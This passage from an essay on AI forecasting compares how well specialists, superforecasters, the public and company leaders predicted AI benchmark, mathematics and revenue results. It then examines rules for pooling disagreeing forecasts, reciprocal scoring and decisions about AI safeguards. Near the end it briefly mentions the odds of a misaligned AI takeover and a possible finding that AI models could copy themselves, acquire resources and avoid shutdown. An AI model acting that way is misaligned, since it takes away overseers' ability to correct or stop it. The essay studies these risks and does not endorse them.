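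At least half the specialists had put their 75th percentile at 41% or higher, so about half of their ranges contained the outcome, which is the right proportion for ranges of this kind. At least three-quarters of the specialists gave a central forecast that was too low. One question isn't enough to show that anyone is well calibrated, but here the specialists' ranges were about wide enough to allow for their low central forecasts. Fewer than half of the public's ranges reached the outcome. This fits the earlier evidence that members of the public give somewhat narrower ranges for AI progress than specialists do, although the public's lower central forecasts would also have made their ranges more likely to miss.

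The forecasts for later dates already look much too low. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026. That is above the specialists' typical 75th percentile for 2030, and 29 points above the public's.

Whether the 94% counts against the forecasts depends on which problems the models solved. The LEAP question covers Tiers 1 to 3, the easier part of the benchmark, and Todd compares the 94% with LEAP's forecasts, so it seems to cover the same tiers. LEAP's question excludes Tier 4, which consists of research-level problems. AI had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once by 12 September, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), but that result combines successes from different models and attempts, so it isn't a single model's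 score.

The problems have changed, however. In May 2026, Epoch AI posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 corrected problems and 5 deleted ones in Tiers 1 to 3, which left 295 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). So 128 of the original 300 problems in those tiers, or 43%, had something wrong with them.

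Under LEAP's rules, if Epoch AI changes the problems, the organisers will try to have current models tested on the April 2025 version. But a correct answer to a faulty problem may not match the answer on file. If that happened with all 128, a model that solved every problem correctly would score only 57% on that version, which is close to the specialists' median for 2027 and inside their typical range for 2030. Some of the errors were probably minor enough for a model to give the expected answer anyway, so the real ceiling may be higher.

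The specialists' forecasts of the score could therefore turn out to be accurate, even though they were several years too slow about what AI could do in mathematics. None of the forecasts allowed for errors in the answer key, and the official scoring may partly hide how slow they were. The score for the end of 2025 predates the corrections, so it is the fairest comparison with the LEAP participants' forecasts, though faulty problems may have lowered it too.

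### The Millennium Prize Problems

LEAP participants also forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems, only one of which had been solved as of 2025. The median specialist gave a 20% chance by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. Specialists disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter giving a chance above 81% and a quarter below 30%.

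Researchers using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the six remaining Millennium problems, in November 2026. Todd also counts another that AI solved in September. LEAP's question has not yet resolved, because it requires a credible report from the Clay institute that AI found a solution, or that people found one and testify to substantial help from AI. In the second case, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that nobody would have been likely to produce it without AI. The question resolves "no" if the institute hasn't reported a solution by the deadline. Todd notes that formal validation can take several years, so the version with a deadline at the end of 2027 could resolve "no" even though the proof exists. The 2030 version leaves more time.

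One in five events forecast at 20% should happen, so the event happening does not by itself make the forecast wrong. It is more surprising that it happened so soon. If the specialists' 20% is spread evenly over the five and a half years from mid-2025 to the end of 2030, only about 5% falls in the first 16 months. Most people would have expected the monthly chance to rise as AI improved, which makes the implied figure even lower. Todd, who took part in LEAP and expected faster progress than most, gave the event a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

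AI researchers did worse. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people who had published at top AI conferences. Their median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054, while the LEAP specialists' forecast of a 60% chance by 2040 implies a median date in the 2030s. The comparison isn't exact, because LEAP's question also counts substantial help from AI, and the specialists answered at least half a year later, when AI was better at mathematics. But the people with the most technical knowledge of AI were not the best at forecasting this result.

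A good forecasting record didn't help either. Murphy and colleagues had accuracy scores from earlier studies for some of LEAP's public participants and checked whether the more accurate ones expected more from AI. The correlations were weak on every question. The less accurate people tended to expect faster progress on the Millennium problems, and their forecasts have held up better so far. The more accurate people gave higher forecasts for AI investment and the use of AI for companionship.

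### Company leaders, enthusiasts and everyone else

In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and concluded that nearly everyone had underestimated AI. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI specialists did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and Todd thinks only slightly. Someone who took their forecast of six months to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

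Epoch AI's review covers a different group: 421 people who found a forecasting survey through the website AI Digest. Most of those with experience in AI had five years of it or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Some of their forecasts appear below with results from Todd and from LEAP. (Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.)

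| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents: 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench, a cybersecurity test, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents: 62% | 82% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents: 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents: $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem, 2025 | AI Digest respondents: 2% | 0.6% |
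| Share of work that AI assists, end of 2025 | Most LEAP participants: 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The AI Digest respondents got FrontierMath almost exactly right, and they answered months before LEAP's specialists, who said 31%. This isn't clear proof of better judgement, because many of them had seen OpenAI's announced score of 24% for its o3 model, while LEAP showed its participants 19%. The AI Digest respondents were badly wrong about revenue. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the right one, the growth they typically expected would have taken revenue only to about $19 billion.

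They also overestimated public concern about AI by a factor of three. Being immersed in AI therefore seems to have helped them predict benchmarks but not the outside world. Todd points out that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic growth by now, so not every forecast was too low.

Todd's ranking of superforecasters below specialists doesn't hold for every question. The two groups agreed about FrontierMath. In spring 2026 they also nearly agreed on the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 3.5 hours for superforecasters, 3.4 for specialists and 3 for the public. Before the survey closed, a model had already passed three hours, so all three forecasts will probably turn out too low. Superforecasters expected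 AI to complete eight-hour tasks in 2028, while specialists expected it in 2030. The 2022 gap between the two groups has largely closed on questions about what AI can do, and on eight-hour tasks it has reversed.

How accurate company leaders look depends on how a grader treats predictions that come true late. Leaders make most of their forecasts in interviews and essays, without percentiles. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, grades well-known predictions against their stated dates. By September 2026 it had settled five and marked four of them as missed. Three of the four came from company leaders: Dario Amodei on AI writing 90% of code, Elon Musk on AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025. This method counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while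 Todd's counts it as slightly optimistic. The site also picks the most publicized predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme.

The fourth miss was Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete. Hinton knew as much about neural networks as anyone, but the prediction also depended on how hospitals work.

Company leaders can see models months before the public does, which should help them forecast the next year but help much less with 2040. They also gain from sounding optimistic, because they need investors. Their recent forecasts may have been accurate because they had better information, or because they are habitually optimistic and progress has only recently been fast enough to match. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's success in mathematics, but so many people make bold public predictions that someone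 was likely to be right.

### Why so many forecasts were too low

Todd's account of his own errors is useful because he gave numbers in advance. In early 2025 he could see that AI had been improving faster since 2024, but didn't know whether that would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. When AI improves at a steady rate, a low score tends to be multiplied by a similar factor each time, though growth has to slow as the score nears 100%. A model that has gone from 2% to 4% is therefore more likely to go from 10% to 20% than from 10% to 12%. Similarly, individuals in the XPT couldn't beat a simple continuation of the trend.

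One of Todd's examples probably overstates how far his forecast missed. He says he forecast 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and that this was higher than most. But LEAP's question was about 1 January 2026, and the median specialist gave 31% for that date and 55% for two years later. The 32% is more likely to be his forecast for the end of 2025, when the score was 40.7%. If so, his error was an ordinary one of about nine points, rather than more than 60.

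The outcomes of three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell within his ranges or are on course to, and in the other two he predicted much too slow a pace. If these were LEAP's usual ranges, a well-calibrated person would get about three out of five. But five forecasts are too few to learn much from, since a person whose ranges contained the outcome 80% of the time would still get three or fewer right about a quarter of the time.

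### From accuracy to extinction risk

In the XPT, the participants who forecast best in the short run did not agree about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of various long-run risks, and none was statistically significant. Agreement among the most accurate forecasters would have been a reason to listen to them.

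This doesn't prove there is no connection. Scores based on 38 questions contain a lot of luck, which weakens any correlation. If only a quarter of the variation in the scores came from skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15. In a group of 169 people, chance alone can produce a correlation of that size. The scores also mix AI with hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so they don't isolate skill at forecasting AI. For now, though, nobody can cite the XPT's most accurate participants in support of either a high or a low estimate.

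The AI Digest survey had a similar result on a narrower question. People who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. One reason, according to Epoch AI, is that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and disagree about how much those scores matter.

Faster progress also does not show by itself that AI is more dangerous. An estimate of extinction risk combines the chance that very capable AI arrives with the chance that it kills everyone if it does, and the results so far are almost entirely about the first. The XPT's median superforecaster put the risk at only 1% even assuming AGI by 2070. Someone with that view who is now certain that AGI will arrive by then could raise their overall estimate to only 1% without ignoring any of the evidence.

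Some of the AI Digest forecasts relate more closely to danger. Respondents estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models during 2025. The median estimate was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. Three-quarters of the respondents had given more than a 10% chance that superhuman AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction, so even a worried group underestimated how soon AI could help a novice make such weapons. The ratings measure what a model could do, but whether anyone comes to harm also depends on safeguards and on what people try to do with the model.

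Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with strong records of forecasting AI got them mostly by taking trend lines seriously, which works less well for politics, the economy and culture. Nardo's example is Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Most of its technical predictions came true, including chatbots that reason in notes to themselves, but most of its political and cultural ones did not. Kokotajlo later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as that scenario, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. By Nardo's argument, that is a good reason to take Kokotajlo and his co-writers seriously on how capable AI will be in 2028, but a weaker reason to trust them on how governments will respond.

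More of the XPT's questions will resolve in 2030, and for some of them, one answer would be much stronger evidence than the other. For example, participants forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. If he does, the result will favour the specialists by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91. Human survival until 2030 would be even weaker evidence, because both groups gave it a chance of at least 99.98%.

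## How to weight specialists, superforecasters and the public

Someone who has to decide about AI risk before the XPT's 2030 questions resolve must combine forecasts that disagree. They have to choose how much weight to give each group and what rule to use to turn the weighted forecasts into one number. For extinction risk, the rule can matter as much as the weights, though people argue mostly about the weights.

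### What earns a forecast weight

A narrow range deserves extra weight only if outcomes fall inside it as often as the forecaster expects. The forecaster must also be able to distinguish cases that are likely to turn out differently, because good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

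Agreement is harder to interpret, because what it implies depends on the evidence each person has seen. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes two experts who start at 50%, look at separate evidence and each come down to 25%. Each piece of evidence divides the odds by three, so together they divide them by nine, and the combined probability should be 10%. If the experts had started at 10% and risen to 25%, the combined probability would be 50% by the same reasoning. If they had both read the same report, the second expert would add nothing and the combined probability would stay at 25%.

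Independence can make up for lower accuracy. Suppose Alice and Amir are AI specialists whose errors each have a variance of 100. They read the same papers, so their errors have a correlation of 0.8, and averaging their forecasts lowers the variance only to 90. Carla's errors have a variance of 200 but are uncorrelated with Alice's. Averaging Alice's and Carla's forecasts lowers the variance to 75, and giving Alice's two-thirds of the weight lowers it to 67. Adding Carla's forecast to Alice's therefore helps more than adding Amir's, even though Amir is more accurate.

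Weighting groups of forecasters differently can't remove an error they all share. Both specialists and superforecasters gave each of the XPT's four AI results less than a 50% chance, so any weighted average of the two groups would also have been below 50%.

### Four rules for combining forecasts

The simplest rule is to take the median. It ignores how extreme the outlying answers are, so a few careless or dramatic numbers have little effect on it. But it relies on the people in the middle being roughly right, and it depends on whom the organisers invited. If all of the XPT's 30 or so AI specialists had given higher numbers than all 88 superforecasters, the overall median would still have been a superforecaster's answer, higher than about two-thirds of that group's answers.

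Another rule is to average the probabilities. This is exactly right when one forecaster has used all the available information but nobody can tell which one. It also keeps a set of forecasts consistent. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which three experts forecast which of three events will happen, and each gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. Averaging gives each event a third, so the probabilities still add up to 100%.

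The geometric mean of odds gives each of those events 32.5%, which adds up to less than 100%. For two people, it is the square root of the product of their odds, converted back to a probability. It is much more sensitive than an average to differences between very small probabilities. It also works well with new evidence. If everyone agrees that some result multiplies the odds by five, they get the same answer whether they revise their forecasts before or after pooling them, whereas with averaging the order changes the answer.

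The fourth rule is to give people unequal weights, usually according to their past accuracy, and then apply one of the other rules.

The choice of averaging method matters most when forecasts are far apart. The concerned and sceptical groups that debated in 2023 ended with median forecasts of 20% and 0.12% for existential catastrophe. The average of the two is about 10%, but the geometric mean of their odds (0.25 and about 0.0012) is about 0.0173, which is a probability of 1.7%. The XPT's medians for extinction from AI were closer, at 3% for AI specialists and 0.38% for superforecasters. Their average is 1.7%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.1%.

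Changing the weights on the 2023 groups has these effects:

| Weight on the concerned group | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5.1% | 0.45% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 75% | 15.0% | 6.2% |

If both groups get equal weight, switching between averaging their forecasts and taking the geometric mean of their odds changes the answer by a factor of six. Raising the concerned group's weight from 25% to 75% changes the average by a factor of three. An equally weighted average gives the same result as a geometric mean of odds with 85% of the weight on the concerned group, so deciding to trust both sides equally leaves most of the question open.

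Readers of *Average probabilities, not log odds* made a good case for the geometric mean of odds, which is equivalent to averaging log odds. One simulated experts who watched the same evidence arrive and stopped watching at random times. Those who watched longest had usually moved furthest from 50%, so giving extreme forecasts more weight helped. Another said that medians and the geometric mean of odds far outperform average probabilities in practice, and results from the forecasting site Metaculus support this. This is the best evidence available, but it comes from questions that have resolved, and the question of extinction by 2100 may be unlike them.

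The simulation also assumed that everyone started at 50%, which makes 0.12% the extreme forecast. In the essay's counterexample, one expert gives a particular sequence of 20 coin flips its ordinary chance of about one in a million, and another gives it 10%. Only someone with remarkable information about the coin could justify 10%, even though it looks more moderate. If people should start with a very low probability of extinction, 20% is the forecast that needs special evidence, and there is less reason to favour 0.12%.

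Averaging forecasts fails when one forecaster is obviously confused. A reader imagined ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery, nine of whom say one in 100 million and one of whom says one in ten. The average is 1%, which would make the ticket a bargain. Another reader replied that the outlier is sometimes the only person who looked up the answer. Nobody can tell these cases apart from the numbers alone, so whoever pools forecasts has to read the explanations too.

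### Why the average of calibrated forecasts is not calibrated

*Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) shows that a weighted average of different, calibrated probability forecasts is itself uncalibrated whenever more than one of them gets some weight.

Suppose an event happens half the time. Two forecasters each run their own test for it, and each test is independently right 80% of the time. A forecaster whose test is positive says 80%, and one whose test is negative says 20%. Both are calibrated. In 1,000 cases, both tests will be positive about 340 times, and the event will happen in 320 of those. The average forecast in those cases is 80%, but the event happens 94% of the time. When both forecasters say 20%, it happens only 6% of the time. Averaging treats the second test as a repeat of the first, so when the forecasters agree, the average is too close to 50%.

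Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is to adjust the average forecast with a curve fitted to past results, but extinction has no past results to fit. It also isn't clear whether the XPT's average of 1.7% should be adjusted up or down. If the two groups had independent evidence and should both have started at 10% before seeing it, the combined figure should be lower than 1.7%, but if they should have started at one in a million, it should be higher.

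Something similar happens with ranges for quantities, because averaging people's probability curves adds the disagreement between them to each person's own uncertainty. In a mathematical example from *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024), averaging three forecasters' curves gives an expected variance of 4.2, while the combined forecast's average squared error is 2.8. Averaging everyone's 25th percentiles, then everyone's medians, and so on, gives a variance of 3.5 in the same example. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) also describes this method as sharper. There was a similar gap in LEAP's question about work hours in 2030, where the middle half of the specialists' pooled curve was 27 percentage points wide, but the typical quartiles they gave were 19 points apart.

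The wider range that averaging produces may still be better if individual forecasters are overconfident. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, suggest that this helps explain why averaging works so well in practice. But *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of 50 years of research, warns that when overconfident experts agree, their average may remain overconfident. AI forecasts run this risk because so many recent ones were too low.

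Gneiting and Ranjan point out that the ideal is to pool people's information and make a single forecast from it. This is rarely possible, because some of the data is confidential and experts often can't say where their intuitions come from. Both obstacles apply to AI. For example, company staff may know about unreleased models that they can't discuss.

### Weights from past accuracy

Weighting people by their records assumes that their scores reflect skill and that the skill carries over to the new question. Small samples make the first assumption risky. If two equally skilled forecasters make independent errors that follow a bell curve, there is about a 50% chance that one will appear at least twice as accurate as the other after four questions, measured by average squared error. After 38 questions, the chance is 3% or 4%.

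Four of the XPT's 38 resolved questions were about AI, and their results favour the specialists by somewhere between 2.5 to 1 and 65 to 1. The ratio is probably nearer the low end because the four results were closely related. At 2.5 to 1, someone who began by trusting specialists and superforecasters equally would give the specialists 71% of the weight, which would raise the average forecast for extinction from AI from 1.7% to 2.3%. Even at 65 to 1, the average would be only 3.0%. Both figures assume that the group that is better at forecasting test scores is also better at forecasting extinction, and there is no evidence for that.

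Forecasters with strong track records also disagree. According to a comment under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, Samotsvety, a well-regarded forecasting team, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no catastrophe happens before sufficiently advanced AI exists. The XPT's superforecasters had given a 2.13% chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity. The questions differ, since an AI takeover need not kill anyone, but probably not by enough to explain a twelvefold gap.

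### Paying people to predict one another

As Astral Codex Ten noted about the XPT, ordinary rewards for accuracy don't work for forecasts of extinction, because nobody can collect a prize after the world ends. The lack of feedback may also affect how people think. Karger and colleagues suggest that XPT participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views as the risk of an embarrassing result fell.

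*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to score forecasts without waiting for the outcome. Organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records, divide them into two teams that don't communicate, and pay each person according to how close their forecast comes to the other team's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that the most accurate answer is the natural one to choose if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy. People get their scores within days, and the method also works for questions that will never resolve, such as how many lives a rejected policy would have saved.

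People rewarded for matching one another may do so without being accurate. In an example from the 2021 paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize if they all give the same number. They could do serious modelling and all answer 500 million, but they would also win if they all answered zero. The proposed solution is to include someone known to work hard, so that the others have to work hard to match that person. This assumes that hard work leads everyone to the same answer, which it hasn't done on AI risk, even after months of debate.

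The method can also hide real disagreement. In the paper's mathematical model, people care about being close to the truth and about being close to the others. The best forecast to submit is

f = (αB + πM) / (α + π)

Here B is the person's own belief, M is the average they expect from the others, α measures how much they care about the truth, and π measures how much they care about the prize. Someone who believes the risk is 20%, expects the others to average 4%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth will answer 8%. A person also gains nothing from using a fact that the other team doesn't know. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams will probably both find such a fact. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But one discovery won't move a median unless the finder convinces many teammates.

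An experiment by Karger and colleagues supports the method. They asked 1,284 people to forecast ten outcomes for 30 June 2021, less than four weeks ahead, including oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 cases. One group was told that the most accurate people would win $100. A second group could win by coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third knew that accuracy wouldn't affect the prizes. The first two groups were about equally accurate in their central forecasts (0.53 and 0.52 on a standardised scale where higher is better), and both beat the third (0.34).

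The experiment can't show whether the method produces good ranges, because people could score better on its second measure by pretending to be certain. That measure added up the squared distances from the outcome to each person's 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. If the temperature turns out to be 75 degrees, someone who gave 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 has an error of 1,125, while someone who gave 80 five times has an error of 125.

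A second study shows that forecasters can agree with each other and still be inaccurate. In August 2020, two teams of forecasters with records of accuracy estimated US deaths from COVID-19 with and without 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams had not communicated, but they ranked the policies in much the same order (a correlation of 0.83). Their combined median forecast for deaths in 2020 was about 280,000, while the actual number was nearly 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, and the count had already reached 317,000 by the end of September. In a survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though on average the difference was only about 15%.

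Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, advise treating such scores warily, as imperfect stand-ins for real outcomes, and trusting them only where they have been shown to reduce noise or bias, or to predict things people can check.

That advice matters for the XPT, where the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave the lowest estimates of AI risk. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* sees this as a point in favour of low estimates, because skill at predicting forecasts may go with skill at predicting events. But the 2021 experiment tested whether the payment rule makes a group try harder, not whether the people who win under that rule are also the best at predicting events.

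### Dividing the work by question

An alternative to using one set of weights is to ask each group the questions it knows best. AI specialists would forecast what AI will be able to do, economists would forecast its effects on growth and jobs, and superforecasters would supply base rates (how often similar things have happened) and check whether the forecast ranges are wide enough.

The record only partly supports trusting a field's own specialists. In the XPT, always doing so would have made forecasts more accurate on AI benchmarks but less accurate on climate technology. The case for trusting economists rests on their training, because the economic forecasts for 2030 and 2050 can't be scored yet.

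Pooling forecasts has a better record. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* quotes an earlier review which found the evidence "virtually unanimous" that combining forecasts makes them more accurate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's scoring of the XPT, the median forecast improved on a typical individual's by over five times the gap between the most and least accurate groups. An equal average of two groups also limits how far too low the probability can be, because it always gives the actual outcome at least half the probability that the better group gave it. The geometric mean of odds doesn't guarantee this. If the concerned group's 20% was right, the average is too low by a factor of 2 and the geometric mean by a factor of 12.

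A forecast that pools all three groups can weight them differently. LEAP's first surveys had up to 1,400 members of the public, 339 specialists and 60 superforecasters, so a simple average would give the public up to 78% of the weight. The public's probabilities deserve little weight, because the public forecast poorly compared with the XPT's participants and its extinction estimates depend heavily on how a question is worded. This doesn't apply to the public's views on how much risk is acceptable, because forecasting skill gives nobody special authority over that.

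It is reasonable to start by combining the forecasts within each group and giving specialists and superforecasters equal weight. On questions about AI's abilities, the weight on AI specialists could rise to perhaps 60% or 70%. On economic questions, economists could replace the AI specialists, who would instead forecast how capable AI will be. Justifying more unequal weights would require many more resolved questions.

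For extinction, dividing the work shows where the disagreement lies. In a survey at the end of the XPT, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. In LEAP's 2026 survey, specialists and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The XPT's groups had also estimated the risk of extinction assuming AGI by 2070, with medians of 1% for superforecasters and 6% for specialists. Multiplying these figures gives:

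| Chance of AGI | Extinction risk using 1% if AGI arrives | Extinction risk using 6% if AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 13% (superforecasters, 2022) | 0.13% | 0.8% |
| 80% (both groups, 2026) | 0.8% | 4.8% |

These figures are rough, because the definitions and dates differ and the products leave out extinction caused by less general AI. But they show that the two groups now agree about the part of the question where specialists have the best claim to extra weight. Their estimates of what would happen after AGI arrives still differ sixfold, and no group has a track record on that question.

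### Acting while experts disagree

Suppose a government could spend $80 billion on a safeguard that would cut the risk of a $10 trillion AI catastrophe by a tenth. One adviser puts the risk at 20% and another at 0.12%, and the government thinks each is equally likely to be right. This is how much loss the safeguard would prevent on average:

| Probability used | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|
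| First adviser: 20% | $200 billion |
| Second adviser: 0.12% | $1.2 billion |
| Average: 10% | $101 billion |
| Geometric mean of odds: 1.7% | $17 billion |

The average is the right number for this decision. A 50% chance of preventing $200 billion in losses and a 50% chance of preventing $1.2 billion give an expected saving of about $101 billion, so the safeguard is worth buying. A government that used the geometric mean would reject it. The safeguard pays for itself even if the two advisers aren't equally credible, as long as the first has at least about a 40% chance of being right. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that the government still couldn't justify the 20% to a sceptical public, and this calculation doesn't resolve that objection.

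Suppose the government could also wait for a year-long evaluation of AI systems that would cost $2 billion. The evaluation has an 80% chance of an alarming result if the first adviser is right and a 10% chance if the second is. Waiting would reduce the safeguard's benefit by 5%.

There is a 45% chance of an alarming result. The government would then be 89% sure that the first adviser is right, and buying the safeguard would bring a net benefit of about $89 billion. After a reassuring result, it would keep its $80 billion. Waiting is therefore worth 0.45 × 89 − 2, or about $38 billion, compared with $21 billion for acting at once. If both advisers had said 10%, acting at once would be worth about the same, but waiting for the evaluation would waste money because there would be no disagreement for it to settle.

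Waiting is not worthwhile if the delay would lose more than about 27% of the benefit, or if the evidence is weak. If an alarming result had a 60% chance when the first adviser is right and a 40% chance when the second is, waiting would be worth only $15 billion. Real evidence about AI risk may be even weaker, because the best short-term crux in the 2023 debate would be expected to narrow the gap between the two sides by only about one percentage point by 2030.

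People who disagree about the risk will often also disagree about whether to wait. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Ezra Karger says the sceptics saw about a 1% chance of a finding that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. To them, waiting for it has almost no value, because they are nearly sure it won't come. A government that is unsure who is right should use its own probability for the finding, and can lose less time by waiting if it starts on the slowest parts of the safeguard in the meantime.
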